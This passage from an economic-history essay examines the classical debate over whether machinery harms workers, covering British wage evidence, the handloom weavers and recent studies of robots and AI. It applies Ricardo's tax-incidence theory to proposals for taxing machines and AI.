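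Marx also used the carpet factory to answer the claim that machinery sets capital free. The manufacturer's capital is £6,000, of which £3,000 a year goes on raw material and, before the change, £3,000 on wages. Afterwards he spends only £1,500 on wages, and the other £1,500 is locked up in the machine. If the machine had cost only £1,000, the remaining £500 would hire about sixteen of the fifty displaced men, or fewer if some of it went on materials.

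Some economists had in mind the food that the fifty men used to buy. Marx replied that this food becomes unsold stock, and that the people who produce it may also lose their jobs if nobody else buys it. In his manuscripts he listed other uses for what the employer saves on wages: sending it abroad, hiring servants or raising the pay of the remaining workers.

New jobs therefore have to come from new saving. Elsewhere in *Capital Volume One*, Marx calculated how much. In his example, an employer with a capital of £500 a week pays 300 workers £1 each and spends the rest on materials and equipment. After bringing in machinery, the employer spends only £100 of the same £500 on wages, and 200 workers lose their jobs. The capital must then grow to £1,500 a week to employ 300 people again. At 5 per cent a year, that takes about twenty-two years, roughly half a working life, and longer if the employer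 adds more machinery in the meantime.

Mill made a similar point with the example of a farmer who pays out 2,000 quarters of corn and harvests 2,400. The farmer turns half of that capital into a permanent improvement of the land. He then employs half as many men and harvests only 1,500 quarters, but his profit rises from 400 quarters to 500. If he saves the extra 100 quarters every year, he can replace the 1,000 he put into the land in ten years, or in about six if the savings themselves earn 20 per cent.

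In another version of the example, the improvement replaces no workers. The same men raise a larger crop, and the farmer wants to keep them all, but he has already spent half of what he needs to pay them. He has to borrow 1,000 quarters that would have employed people elsewhere. On this reasoning, heavy spending on data centres could reduce employment at firms that don't use AI.

Mill did not expect this to happen often. Like Ricardo, he thought improvements come slowly and draw on new savings, and he added that these savings are large in countries that adopt expensive machinery. He thought the railways Parliament approved during the speculation of 1845 would probably have harmed workers if companies had built them all on schedule, but the companies could not raise the money. Senior was more confident than Mill. He accepted Ricardo's example in theory but knew of no recorded case in which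 machinery had reduced a country's output, partly because owners generally paid for machines out of profit or rent. He noted that production of cotton cloth for the home market had risen from 227 million to 400 million yards a year since the power loom arrived. He took more seriously the other exception, in which horses eat food that labourers would have eaten, and believed it was causing much of the distress in Ireland.

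Both arguments depend on the pace of investment. Mill therefore argued that if capital ever went into machinery fast enough to damage the funds for employing labour, legislators should take "measures for moderating its rapidity". He added that they owed particular care to the workers whose trade had disappeared, even when total employment held up.

### New trades and lower pay

In Say's thought experiment, Pliny and Archimedes walk through a modern city and find occupations they could not have conceived of, such as the 30,000 men who print Europe's newspapers at night. Marx looked for such new occupations in the 1861 census of England and Wales and found 94,145 people working in gas, telegraphs, photography, steam navigation and railways, out of a working population of about eight million. Domestic service employed 1.2 million, slightly more than all the textile factories and mines together.

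Marx's count is too narrow a test because, as he acknowledged, machinery also enlarged older trades. If power looms produce four times as much cloth, they need four times as much yarn. Cheap machine-spun yarn also drew people into hand weaving until they and their families numbered about 800,000. The power loom then took over their work, since new work protects labour only as long as people do it more cheaply than the next machine.

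The last mechanism is lower pay, which Wicksell later used to argue against Ricardo. Ricardo had relied on it in his March 1820 letter correcting McCulloch, which Ishii quotes. If one man puts up a steam engine because it is slightly cheaper than labour, and wages then fall, nobody else has a reason to copy him. This works when the machine is only slightly cheaper. If the machine costs a tenth as much as the worker, wages would have to fall by nine-tenths to match it.

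### The dispute as a question about tasks

Economists now often study automation with a task model, in which output comes from many tasks, each done by labour or capital. Automation moves a task from labour to capital. The displacement effect is the resulting loss of work, which reduces labour's share of income. The productivity effect is the gain from doing the task more cheaply, which raises output and therefore demand for the tasks people still do. New tasks in which people have the advantage raise labour's share again. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* uses this framework in words to explain both the weavers' ruin and the later growth of wages.

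The model also shows a weakness in McCulloch's argument that a better machine is like a more skilful worker, so nobody who welcomes skill can object to machinery. Both raise output per head, but workers who become more skilful keep the task, whereas automation transfers the task and the income from it to the machine's owner.

Total wages are labour's share of income multiplied by output. If *s* is that share and *Y* is output, and the number of workers stays the same, the average wage rises after automation only if

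*Y*₁ / *Y*₀ > *s*₀ / *s*₁,

where 0 marks the position before and 1 the position after. Output has to grow by a larger factor than labour's share shrinks.

Suppose an economy has 60 workers, 40 machines and ten tasks. Workers do six of the tasks and machines do four, with each group divided equally among its tasks. Output is 100 times the geometric mean of the number of workers or machines on each task, so each task earns a tenth of total income. At the start, a worker and a machine each earn 10. Then machines become able to do one of the workers' six tasks.

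| Case | Machines | Workers' tasks | Output | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 40 | 6 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Machine does twice as much of the task as a worker | 40 | 5 | 1,050 | 525 |
| Machine does twenty times as much | 40 | 5 | 1,322 | 661 |
| Twice as much, and workers gain a new task | 40 | 6 | 1,072 | 643 |
| Twice as much, and investors add machines | 69 | 5 | 1,378 | 689 |

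Labour's share of output falls from 60 to 50 per cent, so wages rise only if output rises by more than 20 per cent. A machine that halves the cost of the task raises output by only 5 per cent, and wages fall by an eighth. One that does the task at a twentieth of the cost raises output by 32 per cent and wages by 10 per cent. With the number of machines fixed, wages rise only if each machine does more than about 7.6 times as much as a worker. A machine that is slightly better than workers at the task is therefore worse for them than one that is vastly better, provided that they keep the other tasks.

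The fourth case is Say's argument from new products. Workers take up a new task that replaces one of the machines' old ones, and they do it as well as the machines did. Labour's share returns to six-tenths, and a small saving is enough to raise wages.

The last case begins with the same small saving that cut wages by an eighth. Machines have become more profitable, so investors build more of them until each earns 10 again. By then there are 69 machines and wages are 15 per cent higher than before automation. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* gives the general rule that wages follow productivity if output grows in proportion to inputs and capital does not become more expensive as firms demand more of it. The classical dispute over reinvested profits was about whether, and how soon, the second condition holds. AI chips may meet it eventually, but sites with good power connections may not,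 and then much of the gain would go to their owners as rent.

The model leaves out several classical objections. It assumes that all output finds buyers and everyone has a job, so the shortage of customers that worried Sismondi cannot arise. It also assumes that all workers are alike, so a dismissed weaver loses no skill. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* adds that workers who cannot bargain, like those in Britain at the time, may receive little of the gain from higher productivity even when the demand for labour rises. Meeting the condition in the formula therefore makes higher wages possible but does not guarantee them.

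### If AI can also do the new tasks

Earlier machines took over particular operations, and people moved to others. An AI system that could learn a new task as soon as it appeared, and do it more cheaply than a person, would rule out the fourth case in the table. People would still invent products and services, but producing them would not restore labour's share. The hand weavers' new trade lasted for decades before a machine could do it, whereas a trade that AI can enter from the start might never employ many people.

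The other mechanisms would weaken too, because each depends on work that machines cannot do as cheaply. Customers would still spend what they saved, but on goods that take little labour to make. If wages made up only a tenth of the price of those goods, the 10,000 francs that Say's customers saved on flour would cover the wages of fewer than two of the nineteen men. Building the machines would employ few people once AI designed the chips and robots assembled them. Reinvested profits would buy more computing power, but adding machines raises wages only by making the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages rose in the example because workers still had five of the ten tasks.

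Lower pay would still bring some people back to work, but AI would limit what they could earn. If an AI system does a bookkeeper's work for £3,000 a year, no firm has a reason to pay a bookkeeper £30,000, and the limit falls each time computing gets cheaper. The limit would not apply to work that customers want a person to do. The servants in Marx's census suggest that such work can employ a great many people, though the number depends on how people with money choose to spend it.

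Ricardo and Say both considered the extreme case in which machinery could do all the work that labour did. In a letter of June 1821, Ricardo wrote that there would then be "no demand for labour". Say thought that the population need not shrink even then, because total output would be the same, and that the poor might suffer less, because a slump would idle machines, which cannot starve. He did not explain how people without wages would buy the output. They would need to own some of the machines or receive part of the income from them.

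## Who gained and lost from machinery in Britain, and from robots and AI since

Output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 per cent. Allen (2009) calls this gap *Engels' pause*, after Friedrich Engels, whose book on the English working class appeared in 1845. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. If these figures are right, workers as a class were gaining very little from machinery when Ricardo and McCulloch argued about it, though the workers' grandchildren gained a great deal. Other historians dispute how slowly wages grew and whether the gains went to owners instead.

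### How much wages rose

Historians largely agree about money wages in this period and disagree mainly about prices. The best-known pessimistic estimate comes from Charles Feinstein's *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998), which compiled new figures for earnings and living costs, then allowed for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of town life. By this measure, working-class families in the 1850s were on average less than 15 per cent better off than those of the 1780s.

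Gregory Clark, the leading optimist, used building workers' pay in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (2005). He found no trend in real wages before 1800, but much faster growth afterwards than Feinstein did. In a later version of Clark's series, real wages rose by 51 per cent between 1815 and 1851, compared with 21 per cent in Feinstein's. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) compares the main estimates.

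| Estimate | Rise in average real earnings, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Allen | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark (later version) | 47% |

Bread accounts for much of the difference between Clark's and Feinstein's estimates of real wages. Clark at first assumed that bread and flour took 18.5 per cent of a working family's budget, based partly on a 1734 political pamphlet. Feinstein's figure was about 30 per cent, and Clark later raised his own. Clark also inferred the price of bread from the price of wheat, because he suspected that the quality of loaves had changed. If bread was cheap in the 1770s only because it was of poor quality, prices rose less afterwards than the records suggest, and real wages rose more.

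In a 2007 paper, Allen objected that retail prices survive for a standard loaf whose quality the law defined. He explained cheap bread in other ways, including better milling and the end in 1757 of a system that had let bakers charge high mark-ups. He accepted Clark's figures for rents, but his combined index was much closer to Feinstein's than to Clark's. Allen's argument is stronger because he relies on prices that people paid.

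A price index cannot show how much people earned in a year, however. Most estimates start from daily wages, without data on how many days people worked. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages?*, used payments to workers hired by the year and concluded that daily rates understate incomes during the Industrial Revolution. They attribute early growth to an "Industrious Revolution", in which people worked more. Part of their 35 per cent may therefore be pay for extra work rather than higher pay for the same work.

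The choice of years matters too, because prices moved much faster than money wages. Workers were better off in 1821 than in 1819 only because prices had fallen. Some historians blame bad harvests and the Napoleonic Wars for the stagnation before 1815, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, for the slow growth afterwards. If they are right, machines did not cause some of the workers' losses.

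Population growth also held wages down. It sped up from about 0.36 per cent a year before 1770 to 1.13 per cent between 1770 and 1820. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, estimates that the older economy could support growth of just under 0.5 per cent a year without a fall in wages. By 1820 Britain had about 35 per cent more people than that rate would have produced, and if the old relationship between population and wages had held, real wages would have fallen by about a quarter. They rose by 12 per cent instead. Crafts therefore regards slow wage growth as a good outcome in the circumstances. This is a fair answer to the claim that machinery caused wages in general to stagnate, but it does not address the losses of particular workers, such as weavers.

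### Whether profits grew at the expense of wages

Allen believed that capitalists received most of the gains. He calculated profit by subtracting wages and land rent from national income, and estimated that its share of that income rose from about 20 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 40 per cent by the mid-nineteenth. The yearly return on capital rose from about 10 per cent to over 20 per cent.

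Profit is a remainder in this calculation, so understating wages overstates profit by the same amount. The remainder also includes house rents, railway earnings and the reward for running a business well. Surviving accounts partly support Allen. They show that cotton firms earned 9 to 13 per cent on their capital around 1800, and that wool and worsted firms earned 12 to 16 per cent in the 1850s.

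Crafts repeated the exercise with newer national accounts, in which output per worker rose by 38 per cent between 1780 and 1840. This revision alone narrows the gap. He also distinguished between two measures of the real wage. The consumption wage is the money wage divided by the cost of living, and it measures what workers can buy. The product wage is the money wage divided by the price of everything the country produces, and it measures what workers cost their employers in terms of output. Labour's share of national income depends on the product wage.

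Both men put labour's share at 55.8 per cent in 1800. By 1840 the product wage was 34.2 per cent higher and output per worker was 26.4 per cent higher, so labour's share in 1840 was

55.8 × 1.342 / 1.264 = 59.2 per cent.

The consumption wage had risen by only 16.3 per cent. Putting that figure into the same formula gives 51.3 per cent, close to Allen's estimate of 49. The choice of price index therefore explains about eight of the ten points between the two estimates.

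| Share of national income, % | 1770 | 1800 | 1830 | 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour, Crafts | 61.0 | 55.8 | 60.7 | 60.2 |
| Labour, Allen | 56.5 | 55.8 | 49.9 | 44.4 |
| Labour, Clark | 58.4 | 57.7 | 62.4 | 65.1 |
| Capital, Crafts | 17.2 | 25.9 | 24.2 | 31.3 |
| Capital, Allen | 21.8 | 25.9 | 35.0 | 47.1 |
| Land, Crafts and Allen | 21.8 | 18.3 | 15.1 | 8.5 |

Crafts uses the right wage for this question, because national income consists of what a country makes, not what its workers buy. Allen also found a fall in labour's share using current prices, from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841, but he relied on older estimates of national income. His later work, however, uses social tables, in which contemporaries estimated the size and income of each class, and puts labour's share at 56.6 per cent in both 1798 and 1846. On balance, the evidence suggests that labour's share did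 not fall much.

Workers' purchases fell behind output mainly because British cotton exports were getting rapidly cheaper, while workers spent most of their money on food. Cotton goods made up 42 per cent of exports by 1814–16. Food took about three-quarters of a worker's budget and clothing only about a tenth. Foreign customers therefore received much of the benefit of cheap cloth. This weakens Say's argument about the money that customers save, because foreign customers had no particular reason to spend it on British labour.

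Between 1770 and 1860, capital's share of income rose and land's fell by more than half, whatever happened to labour's share. Ricardo had expected the opposite, because he thought the move to poorer soil would raise rents and squeeze profits. On Crafts's figures, labour's share stayed about the same, so the shift was from landlords to manufacturers.

### The handloom weavers

In cotton, machines first helped one large group of workers, the handloom weavers, and then ruined them, which national averages don't show. In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours. With the spinning mule of 1780 it took 2,000, and by about 1795 it took 300. Weaving was still done by hand, and factories made far more yarn than the existing weavers could use, so weavers' earnings rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to a peak of 276 pence in 1805. People recalled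 weavers of the 1780s and 1790s earning 40 shillings (480 pence) for a four-day week.

The trade was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so many former spinners took it up. This was much like the compensation Say and McCulloch described, since workers who lost one task moved to a related one that the machine had made more valuable. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, suggests that the success of spinning helps explain why Ricardo was at first relaxed about machinery.

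Weavers' pay then fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830, back to its level of sixty years earlier. A family of six near Colne in Lancashire could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 but only 12 shillings in 1833, which left less than 8 shillings for food and everything else after rent and loom repairs. A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated that a weaver's wage could buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

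Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the collapse in hand weavers' pay to the power loom, as does Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*. Judging by the dates, the power loom is a better explanation for why pay never recovered than for why it began to fall. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813. Even if each had done the work of seven and a half hand weavers, a rate reached only in the mid-1820s, they would have replaced 18,000 of the 212,000 hand weavers. Yet average pay across the cotton industry fell from 200 pence in 1806 to 150 pence in 1815, while factory pay barely moved, so the weavers must already have lost a great deal. Newcomers were still crowding into the trade, and the war disrupted its markets. Power looms became serious competition only towards 1820, when there were about 14,000 of them, and by 1833 there were at least 100,000.

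| Year | Handloom weavers | Cotton factory workers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | 60,000 | 168,000 |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 | 274,000 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 | 366,000 |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 187,000 | 427,000 |
| 1847 | 53,000 | 277,000 | 330,000 |
| 1862 | 3,000 | 452,000 | 455,000 |

McCulloch could cite the last column as support, since the cotton industry employed more people in 1862 than when the power loom was new. But Marx was right about who got the jobs. Women and children made up most of the early factory workforce, and a weaver who was forty in 1820 would have been past eighty when total employment reached its new peak. Wicksell's idea that workers can keep their jobs by accepting less pay also describes the weavers quite well. Their numbers did not fall for a decade after 1820, but their wages kept falling.

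They stayed partly because Lancashire offered them little other work. Cotton factories did not expand quickly until the 1820s, and spinning was already mechanised. Coal miners in Lancashire earned about the same money wage in 1822 as in 1800, so mining was not short of workers either.

The historian E. P. Thompson gave another reason, which Acemoglu and Johnson take up. Weavers at home chose their own hours and could talk or sing as they worked alongside their families. Factory work meant long shifts under an overseer, in towns with appalling sanitation. In parts of Manchester, 33 privies served 7,095 people. Some weavers accepted less money to avoid all this, so comparing wages understates what they lost by moving to factories. Employers in the same district also agreed not to hire each other's former workers, while the law prevented workers from bargaining together. Ricardo's analysis leaves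 all this out because he asked only how machinery affected the demand for labour.

### Why wages began to rise

Real earnings in Britain rose by about 16 per cent from 1800 to 1840, on the figures Crafts uses, and by 22 per cent in the next twenty years. Allen attributes the faster growth to capital accumulation. In his model, firms could hardly substitute capital for labour, partly because every new job in a growing town required housing and other construction. When technology made workers more productive, there was too little capital to go with them. Capital owners therefore earned higher returns, and wages stagnated until investment caught up.

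A simplified version of the model, which leaves out land, shows how this works. Let *a* be the yearly growth in workers' productivity due to technology, *k* the growth of capital per worker and *s* capital's share of income. Let *e* be the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily firms can replace labour with capital, which is close to zero when they need the two in fixed proportions. The growth of the real wage is then

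*w* = *a* + (*s* / *e*)(*k* − *a*).

Allen estimated *e* at about 0.2, and *s* was roughly 0.3. Between 1800 and 1830, technology raised productivity by 1.3 per cent a year but capital per worker grew by only 0.37 per cent, so the formula gives wage growth of about −0.1 per cent a year. Between 1830 and 1860, the two rates were 1.4 and 1.06 per cent, and the formula gives wage growth of about 0.9 per cent. Allen's measured rates of wage growth were zero in the first period and 0.86 per cent in the second.

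Profits funded the extra capital. Capitalists saved about a fifth of their income, landlords about a seventh, and workers on average nothing. As profits grew, investment rose from 6 per cent of national income in 1760 to 11 per cent in the 1830s. This closely matches Ricardo and Mill's expectation that owners' savings would eventually repair the harm. It contradicts Marx's forecast that workers would go on losing, but the repair took about forty years. When Allen ran the model without population growth, the pause in wage growth disappeared, because investors no longer had to equip so many new workers.

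The model's weak point is the fall in labour's share. Allen set the model up so that this share fell from 68 to 58 per cent between 1770 and 1860, but Crafts denies that any such fall took place. If Crafts is right, capital was less scarce than Allen supposed, and the shift towards profits that the model explains was much smaller than he assumed.

Acemoglu and Johnson give more weight to new tasks and to workers' power. Railways and heavy industry created new kinds of work, and factories began to need designers, repairers and clerks. Acemoglu and Johnson date most of this to after 1850. But the share of lower-middle-class families in the social tables rose from 8.6 per cent in 1798 to 15.4 per cent in 1846, which suggests an earlier start. If new tasks were already spreading during the stagnation, it is harder to credit them with ending it.

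Unions and the vote came too late to have begun the recovery. Fewer than a tenth of adult men could vote before 1832, and the reform of that year did little for working men. Only in 1867 did many urban workmen get the vote, and only in 1871 did unions gain secure legal status. Real earnings had already risen by 35 per cent between 1830 and 1860. Parliament did restrict child labour in factories from 1833, and political power may well have helped workers keep their share later.

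Cheaper food is the remaining possible explanation for the recovery in wages. Parliament repealed the Corn Laws in 1846, and imports of American grain rose sharply after 1870. If cheap food had driven the recovery, the consumption wage should have grown much faster than the product wage. Between 1840 and 1860 the consumption wage grew by 22 per cent and the product wage by 20 per cent, so most of the rise had other causes. The test is imperfect because British farm produce counts in both price indices. Allen also found that his model, which leaves out American grain, tracked wages after 1870 fairly well.

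Several of these causes were at work in the same decades, so one country's history cannot separate them cleanly. The dates are evidence against the vote as the starting point and against food as the main cause. They do not show whether capital or new tasks mattered more, and each may have needed the other.

### Robots and the first studies of AI

*Robots and Jobs* (2020), by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, compares American local labour markets that adopted industrial robots quickly between 1990 and 2007 with those that did not. Because firms might buy robots for reasons that also affect hiring, the study used the spread of robots in the same industries in Europe to predict each area's exposure to them. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4 per cent. These figures account for the benefit other areas get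 from cheaper goods.

The results were different in Germany, which had many more robots per worker. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth and colleagues, 2021) found that robots reduced manufacturing employment but that new service jobs made up the loss. Many of the workers most exposed to robots stayed with their employers and did other tasks. The two studies resemble the two halves of the cotton story, with Ricardo's harm appearing in America and McCulloch's compensation in Germany. The outcome therefore seems to depend on what else the workers can do and whether their employers keep them.

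Automation has probably affected the distribution of wages more than their average. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 500 groups of American workers, defined by characteristics such as education, age and sex. They attributed 50 to 70 per cent of the change in the wage structure since 1980 to falling relative pay among groups that specialised in routine tasks in rapidly automating industries. This kind of comparison shows which groups fell behind others, but it is much weaker evidence of what all of them would have earned without the machines.

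The evidence on generative AI is newer and less settled. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations, including teachers, journalists and programmers, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers reported saving about 3 per cent of their time. Chatbots had no detectable effect on their earnings or hours, and the study could rule out average effects larger than about 2 per cent.

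In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found from American payroll records that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations, after allowing for changes that affected a whole firm. Older workers in the same occupations had no similar decline. Employment adjusted more than pay did, and the losses were concentrated where people used AI to replace work rather than to assist it.

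These results are compatible, since a survey of people already in work will miss most of the effect if firms keep their existing staff and hire fewer beginners. In the American study, technology hiring may have been falling for other reasons, such as higher interest rates, although the study's comparison within firms partly controls for this. Both studies cover only the first few years of chatbots. If the pattern lasts, it will differ from the British one, in which the factory jobs went to young recruits rather than older weavers.

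### Whether labour's share has fallen

Many arguments for taxing AI capital start from the claim that labour's share of income has been falling in rich countries. Crafts cites several studies that attribute a substantial part of the fall to technology, including one by the International Monetary Fund in 2017. In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (2026), Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, denies that there is a fall to explain. He used official American data to calculate labour's share of net income, which excludes taxes on production and the wearing out of equipment. He found that the share rose until the early 2000s, declined modestly and has returned to near its long-run average of 69 per cent.

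Subtracting wear makes a large difference to labour's measured share when equipment has a short life. Suppose a firm adds £100 of value to its materials, pays £60 in wages and loses £10 of equipment to wear. Labour gets 60 per cent of the gross figure and 67 per cent of the £90 that remains after wear. If the firm then changes equipment, so that wear rises to £15 and wages fall to £57, labour's share falls to 57 per cent of the gross figure but stays at 67 per cent of the net.

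Michel's measure is better for judging whether owners are getting richer at workers' expense. In the example, owners' income fell from £30 to £28, so they are not. But workers also lost £3, which now goes to replacing equipment, much as food went to the horses on Ricardo's farm. AI chips become obsolete within a few years and have to be replaced, so a steady net share would not prove that AI had not affected wages.

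Michel also argues that investment in technology mostly raises wages, and cites a review that found that 1 per cent more capital per worker raises them by about 3 per cent. That figure is hard to believe. In the formula used above for Britain, the effect is capital's share divided by the elasticity of substitution. With capital's share at 31 per cent, an effect of 3 per cent requires an elasticity of about 0.1, half of Allen's very low figure for 1810. More capital still tends to raise wages, though by less than the review found, as long as it does not take over the workers' tasks.

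On Crafts's figures, labour's share of national income was slightly higher in 1830 than in 1800, but weavers lost most of their income over the same period. A stable national share is therefore not evidence that large groups of workers have escaped harm, and the case for helping those who are harmed does not depend on a fall in that share.

### How far the British case carries over to AI

The machines of the Industrial Revolution affected a small part of the economy. Textiles, metals and machine-making still employed only 13.4 per cent of British workers in 1851, and steam power added just 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830. Steam's largest contribution, about 0.4 points a year, came between 1850 and 1870, nearly a century after James Watt's patent. Machinery could therefore ruin the weavers without changing the national average much, and other trades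 had decades to adapt. Knowable Magazine reports an estimate by International Monetary Fund economists that AI may affect as many as 40 per cent of all jobs. If AI spreads quickly, the gain in output and the number of people displaced at once could both be far larger than any recorded in Britain.

Allen's explanation of the recovery does not transfer easily either. He assumed that better technology lets each worker do the work of more people, so workers gained once there was enough capital to equip them. In the task model, more capital helps workers only if some tasks remain that machines cannot do. British workers in 1850 still had many such tasks. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Knowable Magazine that an AI able to perform any cognitive task might leave few economic roles that only people could fill. British history cannot test that case, because no machine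 of the period came close to having that ability.

Acemoglu and Johnson are more hopeful, because they think firms and governments can choose whether to develop AI that replaces workers or AI that gives them new tasks. The economist David Autor, who shares this view, points to a study in which health workers with no experience of lung ultrasound took good images with help from an AI tool. Such examples show that AI can open skilled tasks to more people, but not that employers will prefer these tools when replacing the worker is cheaper.

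The length of the British adjustment may be its most useful lesson for AI. Weaving paid 276 pence a week in 1805. By 1830, when a man who had taken up the trade at twenty in 1805 was forty-five, it paid 75 pence, and general wages had hardly begun to rise. To help him, a compensating transfer would have had to reach him within those twenty-five years.

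## What classical tax theory implies for a tax on machines

Displaced workers asked Parliament for help, and some asked it to tax the machines. Ricardo answered two of these requests as a Member of Parliament. His *Principles* contains a full theory of who ends up paying a tax, but he did not apply it in his chapter on machinery. Together, the theory and the chapter suggest that a tax on machines would help workers only under fairly narrow conditions.

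### What workers asked for and how Parliament answered

In February 1821, 700 London ropemakers petitioned the House of Commons about a machine they called "The Devil". According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, they complained that six or seven men with the machine did the work of ninety-seven, and that two-thirds of the trade could no longer earn a living. They recommended that the chancellor of the exchequer tax the machine. A Member named Curwen replied that, when an earlier petition came up, all the most intelligent Members had agreed that discouraging machinery would greatly injure the country. The House took no further action on the petition.

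John Maxwell, a Scottish MP, had made a more careful case for the cotton weavers in June 1820. According to Hansard, he argued that the state in effect taxed hand weaving by taxing the goods weavers had to buy to live, while manufacturers paid no tax on the capital they put into power looms. He wanted a committee to find out how much of the power loom's advantage came from this exemption, but he did not want to do away with machinery. Twenty years later, a weaver told a government inquiry that the power loom "ought to pay as much as the hand-loom weaver pays" (reprinted in *The Industrial Revolution*). This argument for equal treatment does not depend on whether machinery reduces employment overall.

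According to Hansard, when Manchester weavers later petitioned against machinery, Maxwell told the House that he now doubted the wisdom of taxing it and would rather cut taxes on working people. Cutting those taxes would narrow the same gap without making machines more expensive.

Ricardo opposed Maxwell's motion in 1820, when he still thought machinery harmless to workers. He said that government should remove restrictions on trade, and that Maxwell's principles would violate the sacredness of property. By May 1823, when weavers from Stockport asked for a minimum wage and compensation, he had published his new chapter. According to Hansard, he told the House that machinery could harm the working classes generally, not just people in one trade. But he "would not tolerate any law to prevent the use of machinery", because other countries would go on using it and undersell Britain. He advised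 workers to improve their position through forethought and prudence, by which he meant having fewer children.

This answered a demand that the weavers had only partly made. Foreign competition is a reason not to ban machines or tax them heavily, but not a reason to refuse compensation paid out of some other tax. Attwood, the Member who presented the petition, disagreed with the weavers about wages and machinery. He still thought their claim to compensation raised a difficult question that nobody could settle by repeating that machinery benefits the country as a whole, but Ricardo did not address that question.

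William Gillon, the Member for Falkirk, made the claim again in 1835, this time naming a sum, when Maxwell proposed a bill to set minimum rates of pay for hand weaving. Hansard's *Hand-loom Weavers* records that Gillon reminded ministers of the £20 million Parliament had voted to West Indian proprietors when it abolished slavery, and challenged them to propose the same for the weavers. That would have been £25 for each of the 800,000 people said to live by weaving. One experienced weaver at the time reported earning 5s. 6d. a week, or about £14 a year. Ministers opposed the bill and made no such offer.

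In the same debate, John Bowring said that some members of the committee behind the bill would willingly have taxed machinery. Gillon had wanted duties heavy enough to make hand labour as cheap as the machine. Bowring opposed both the tax and the minimum wage but thought the tax more logical, because a minimum wage alone would make hand weaving more expensive and so give "a new premium to the power-loom". Joseph Hume, another opponent of the bill, said he would vote for a property tax or for lower duties on manufactured goods, which comes close to Maxwell's second remedy.

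Most of the help offered to the weavers was encouragement to leave the trade. Bowring recommended jobs in power-loom factories and lessons in design. A commissioner quoted in *The Industrial Revolution* thought the weaver's best friends were those who would "advise and assist him" to find other work. *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers*, by the Select Committee on Emigration, had already named the power loom in 1827 as a new cause of surplus labour in some manufacturing districts. Maxwell replied that the weavers had no other work to go to, because farming had too many workers and other trades kept newcomers out.

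The one general form of support was poor relief, which parishes paid for with a local tax on property. It was a kind of compensating transfer, though it went to the destitute whatever the cause of their poverty. Ricardo disliked it because he thought it encouraged workers to have more children than the demand for labour could support. Sismondi argued in *New Principles of Political Economy* (1819) that employers should instead support their workers through sickness, slack trade and old age, but he admitted that he could not say how to put this into law. Mill wanted legislators to look after displaced workers, but he too proposed no definite measure.

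British law could not have protected everyone harmed by machinery. Bowring told the House that the United States had bought nearly 800,000 pieces of Indian cotton in 1800 and fewer than 4,000 in 1830. Many weavers in Dacca had starved, and most of the others had gone into farming. He meant to show that no wage law could have saved them. Compensation is also limited, since a state that taxes the gains from machinery at home will not usually pay the people whom machinery ruins abroad.

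### Who pays a tax on rent

Ricardo thought that a tax on true land rent would fall wholly on landlords. Suppose three plots yield 180, 170 and 160 quarters of wheat for the same outlay. The worst plot pays no rent and therefore no tax. Its costs determine the price of wheat, so the tax does not change the price or the harvest. The landlords of the better plots collect 20 and 10 quarters, and they cannot raise the rent to cover the tax, because their tenants would then do better on the worst plot. The tax does not fall on new land either, since land that has only just come into use pays no rent. John Stuart Mill agreed, writing in a passage reprinted in *The ABC of taxation* that such a tax "merely takes so much from the landlord and transfers it to the State".

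The result is very different if the state charges every plot the same amount. Suppose wheat sells for £4 a quarter and the tax is £16 a plot. The farmer on the worst plot has to recover £16 from 160 quarters, so he will give up unless the price rises by 2 shillings a quarter. Customers then pay £51 more for the 510 quarters. The state receives £48, and the other £3 goes to the landlords of the two better plots, whose rents of 20 and 10 quarters are now worth more. The £16 is invented, but Ricardo also concluded that an equal land tax would be "a profit to the landlord of the more fertile lands". A fixed yearly charge on every data centre would likewise enrich the owners of the best sites, if centres on poorer sites set the price of computing.

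The part of a farm's rent that pays for buildings and fences is profit. If the state taxes it, nobody will put up new buildings on the poorest land until the price of corn covers the tax, so consumers end up paying. Ricardo expected landlords to find ways to separate this payment from the rent for the land itself. A landlord might, for example, lend his tenant the money to build and collect interest instead of rent. This does no harm, because it exempts the part that the state ought not to tax. But a landlord also has an incentive to describe as much of his rent as possible as payment for buildings, and the owner of a leading AI model would have the same incentive to describe rent as a return on research.

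Some goods yield rent because nobody can produce more of them. Ricardo gave the example of rare wines, which already sell for the most that customers will pay. A grower cannot add a tax to the price, so the tax comes out of the vineyard's rent. The same would be true of corn only if a country already farmed all its land as intensively as it could.

### Who pays a tax on profits

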